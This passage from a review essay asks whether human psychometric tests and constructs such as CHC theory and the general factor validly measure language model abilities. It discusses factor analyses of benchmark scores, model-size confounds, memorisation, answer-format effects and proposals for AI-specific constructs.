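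Other studies support this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises work in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers did not form the five expected factors, even where the usual reliability statistic was acceptable. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks and were sometimes negatively correlated with it.

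These are all questionnaires about attitudes or character, on which a model can describe itself in any way. An ability test at least requires the model to perform a task, so these failures are weaker evidence against capability indicators.

The evidence on ability tests is thinner. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave ten models Raven's puzzles as pictures and as text. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles but only 43 to 44% of the text ones, while the models did better with text. The best models matched or beat people on the text version, so the choice of format could reverse a researcher's conclusion about who reasons better. The human figures are rough, because only nine people took each text version and the picture result comes from an earlier study. The text puzzles were also new, not translations of the pictures.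 Khoja and Hiscott's comparison, which also favoured text, avoids that weakness because it used the same problems in both forms.

### Why models are an odd sample

A full check of invariance needs a sample of AI systems, and nobody has settled what would make that sample representative. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified copies of a few originals. Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers tune them to do well on known benchmarks. The models are therefore not independent cases in the way that unrelated people in a psychological study would be, and their scores may partly reflect preparation for the tests.

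Ilić and Gignac (2023) had to use considerable judgement to choose a sample of models for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates and models that were no longer on the website, which left 2,415. They then dropped models of the same size with similar names, leaving 591. Names are only a rough guide to whether models share a common origin, but the results barely changed between the larger and smaller samples.

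Related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a sample has 600 models in 30 families of 20, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8. For estimating an average, the sample gives about as much information as 37 independent models (600 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.8)). Adding more models to the same families would barely increase that figure.

### The factor structure of AI scores

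Several groups have used factor analysis or similar methods to see whether AI capabilities divide up as human abilities do. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). The three correlated only moderately. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which suggests that the factors are partly separate. But the sample was small and the factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

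Ilić and Gignac tested the human structure more directly. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from CHC theory and tried to fit a model with those four under a general factor. The model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading fitted much better. This does not rule out a CHC structure, because the tests did not cover memory, vision or speed, and knowledge and reading are hard to separate in people too.

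Later analyses use newer models or more tests, and three of them were done for practical reasons. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) are about saving money by running fewer benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits cybersecurity tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
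| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% by all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% by the general factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variation by the largest |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| *Submodular Benchmark Selection* | 5,452 | 57 school and professional subjects | 2 | 90% |
| *Submodular Benchmark Selection* | 118 | 114 | 8 | 90% |
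| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | 2 | – |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 1 | 95% |

The studies use different methods, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, one dimension dominates in most of them, and more strongly than in people, where the general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variation. The number of dimensions also depends on the tests. Two components are enough for the 57 subjects, which all come from one multiple-choice benchmark, but eight are needed for a mixture of 114 benchmarks.

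AI benchmarks on different subjects correlate almost as strongly as benchmarks on the same subject. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories measured largely separate capabilities, the second figure should be much lower.

Classifying tests by human abilities can also put a test in the wrong group. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and Ilić and Gignac classed it as a test of fluid reasoning. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading, but at only 0.45 with a quantitative reasoning test they had also classed as fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues' analysis also grouped HellaSwag with comprehension.

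### General ability or shared scale?

A general factor means that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, but it does not establish why. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern from the stronger idea that a single capacity produces it. Psychologists have argued over whether the general factor in people reflects a single capacity since at least 1916. That year, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can also arise if tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes.

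In AI, the obvious alternative cause of correlated scores is model size. If two capabilities are unrelated inside a model but each correlates with model size at 0.8, their scores will still correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). That correlation will vanish among models of the same size. Kearns found the same average correlation, 0.64, between 19 tasks, but removing the effect of size lowered it only to 0.48.

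So size alone does not explain the pattern. But Kearns measured size by parameter count, and models with the same count can differ greatly in how much data they learned from and how well their developers trained them. These differences could account for much of the remaining correlation.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusion created by model size, because it broke up into several smaller factors in an analysis that adjusted for size. That analysis also converted the scores to a different scale. When Kearns converted the scores without adjusting for size, the three largest factors were almost the same as with both changes, explaining 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. The conversion, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the general factor.

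Pooling old and new models also raises the correlations, as Krakauer and Epoch AI both warn. In Krakauer's data, however, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 for eight models released within about a year, so large age differences do not fully explain the high correlations. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% for those models to 64% for models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That could mean AI capabilities are becoming more specialised, but the later group has only four models.

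Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension accounts well for scores on 39 benchmarks, and names the leftover pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. That pattern may have more to do with developers than with human abilities.

Factor analysis also cannot detect a capability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. If every model scored zero, the scores would not vary and no memory factor could appear, however important memory is. A strong general factor is therefore good evidence that current models differ mainly in overall strength, but weak evidence that one general ability underlies their performance.

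Experiments could settle more than further correlational studies could. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers can change a model's training and measure the result, which psychologists can rarely do with people. AI researchers could train copies of one model on different skills and see what else improves. If training in law also improved chemistry and planning, that would be evidence of a general ability. If it improved only law, the correlations between scores in those subjects would probably come from developers improving everything at once.

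### Memorised answers, wording and shortcuts

Even a test based on a sound construct can give misleading scores if a model has memorised some of the answers. For example, a model that can solve 60% of new questions will score 70% on a test if it has memorised a quarter of the answers (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6). People can memorise leaked questions too, but they would struggle to memorise all 10,042 in HellaSwag.

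One check is to create a new test in the same way as the old one. When researchers did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Memorisation could explain the change, but so could small differences in how people chose the images. Either way, the result is more worrying for comparisons with people than for comparisons between models. If every model's score fell by ten points, their ranking would stay the same, but a claim that they had reached the human average might no longer be true.

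The answer format can change even the ranking. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the same 200 text puzzles with eight answer options and with no options:

| Test-taker | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| People (nine per format) | 43.0% | 44.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 score about the same in one format and 22 points apart in the other, although both formats are supposed to measure the same construct.

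Translating questionnaires causes similar problems. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared models' answers in English with their answers in seven other languages, and found differences of 5 to 20.2% in 43 of 112 categories. Psychologists check translated tests because translation can change people's answers, but they rarely have to consider whether the same person will seem to have a different personality in each language.

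A shortcut is a way to get a good or plausible score without using the ability being measured. A very simple one on personality questionnaires is to agree with every statement. If "agree" is worth 4 points out of 5, a model that does this scores 4 for extraversion on "is talkative" and 2 on "tends to be quiet", which is reverse-scored. Its average is 3, well within the normal human range, even though the two answers contradict each other.

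In ability tests, shortcuts are harder to spot because they produce correct answers. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that language models do better when the right answer is a common string of words, which should not matter to someone who has worked out the answer. Testers can check for this by comparing performance on versions of a problem with common and rare answers. The review by Bean and colleagues includes a checklist for benchmark designers, but a checklist cannot replace these experiments.

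### Whether to stop using human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests to measure AI's traits. They argue that a test includes both its questions and a scoring system that psychologists have calibrated on a particular population. They compare giving a human test to an AI with using a university entrance exam to measure the intelligence of small children. They would still use benchmarks to rank models, but would develop new constructs from the ways AI systems differ. For example, anxiety may mean nothing in a language model, but the rate at which its accuracy falls as a text gets longer could be very informative. Kearns similarly argues that CHC theory cannot be applied to language models without distorting the theory.

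Chollet also favours purpose-built tests, such as his ARC puzzles. He would keep much of the psychologists' method but leave out crystallised abilities.

The main difficulty with new constructs is the time needed to validate them. Psychologists proposed working memory as distinct from short-term memory in 1974 and were still gathering evidence for the distinction in 1999. AI systems may change fundamentally in a fraction of that time. A test designed for AI systems is not automatically valid either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that models' descriptions of themselves on a questionnaire designed for them did not match their behaviour.

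The best case for keeping human constructs is that researchers can redesign the tests and check what the scores predict. Haznitrama and colleagues redesigned a test of spatial working memory in which the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. They gave the models a full record of earlier moves, so the models had to use the information but didn't have to remember it. The 11 people they tested scored 0.90 out of 1 without a record and 0.98 with one, which suggests remembering was people's main difficulty. Several models scored near zero on the hardest picture version despite having the record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a text description along with the picture.

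This is more informative than a score alone because it shows where each group goes wrong. But the new version leaves out holding information in mind, which is half of what psychologists mean by working memory, so "spatial updating" would be a more accurate name.

The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hardest for people and for models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as people matched one another, while the other eight models showed no match or the opposite pattern. Human constructs may therefore fit some models better than others, which is a problem for any claim about "AI" in general.

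Their predictions had mixed success. The average score on the redesigned tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, but any reasonable test might do that when one dimension explains most of the variation in scores. The picture version of Raven's puzzles is better evidence. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, which also consists of visual puzzles, and at only 0.09 with the general average. A test of a distinct ability should show this pattern, but with six models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.87 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The other two tests correlated at 0.43 and 0.24 with tasks meant to need the same abilities, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

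ADeLe offers broader support for this side, because ratings of mostly human-derived abilities help predict whether a model will succeed on new tasks. Constructs derived from AI data have not yet shown a clear advantage. Kearns used such constructs to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. They did better than the usual statistical summary on 12 of 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

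A fair comparison would use new tasks and models from developers whose systems played no part in building the measures. Researchers would predict each result separately from a single general score, a profile of human abilities, and a profile of AI-specific constructs. If the human profile predicted best, that would favour keeping the human constructs and redesigning the tests. If the AI-specific profile predicted best, Sühr and colleagues would have a strong case for replacing the human constructs. If neither profile predicted better than the general score, there would be little reason to report either one for prediction.

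Even if the human profile won, that would not show that a score means the same thing in a machine as in a person. To show that, people would have to take the same tests as the machines, and the loadings and intercepts would have to match in both groups.
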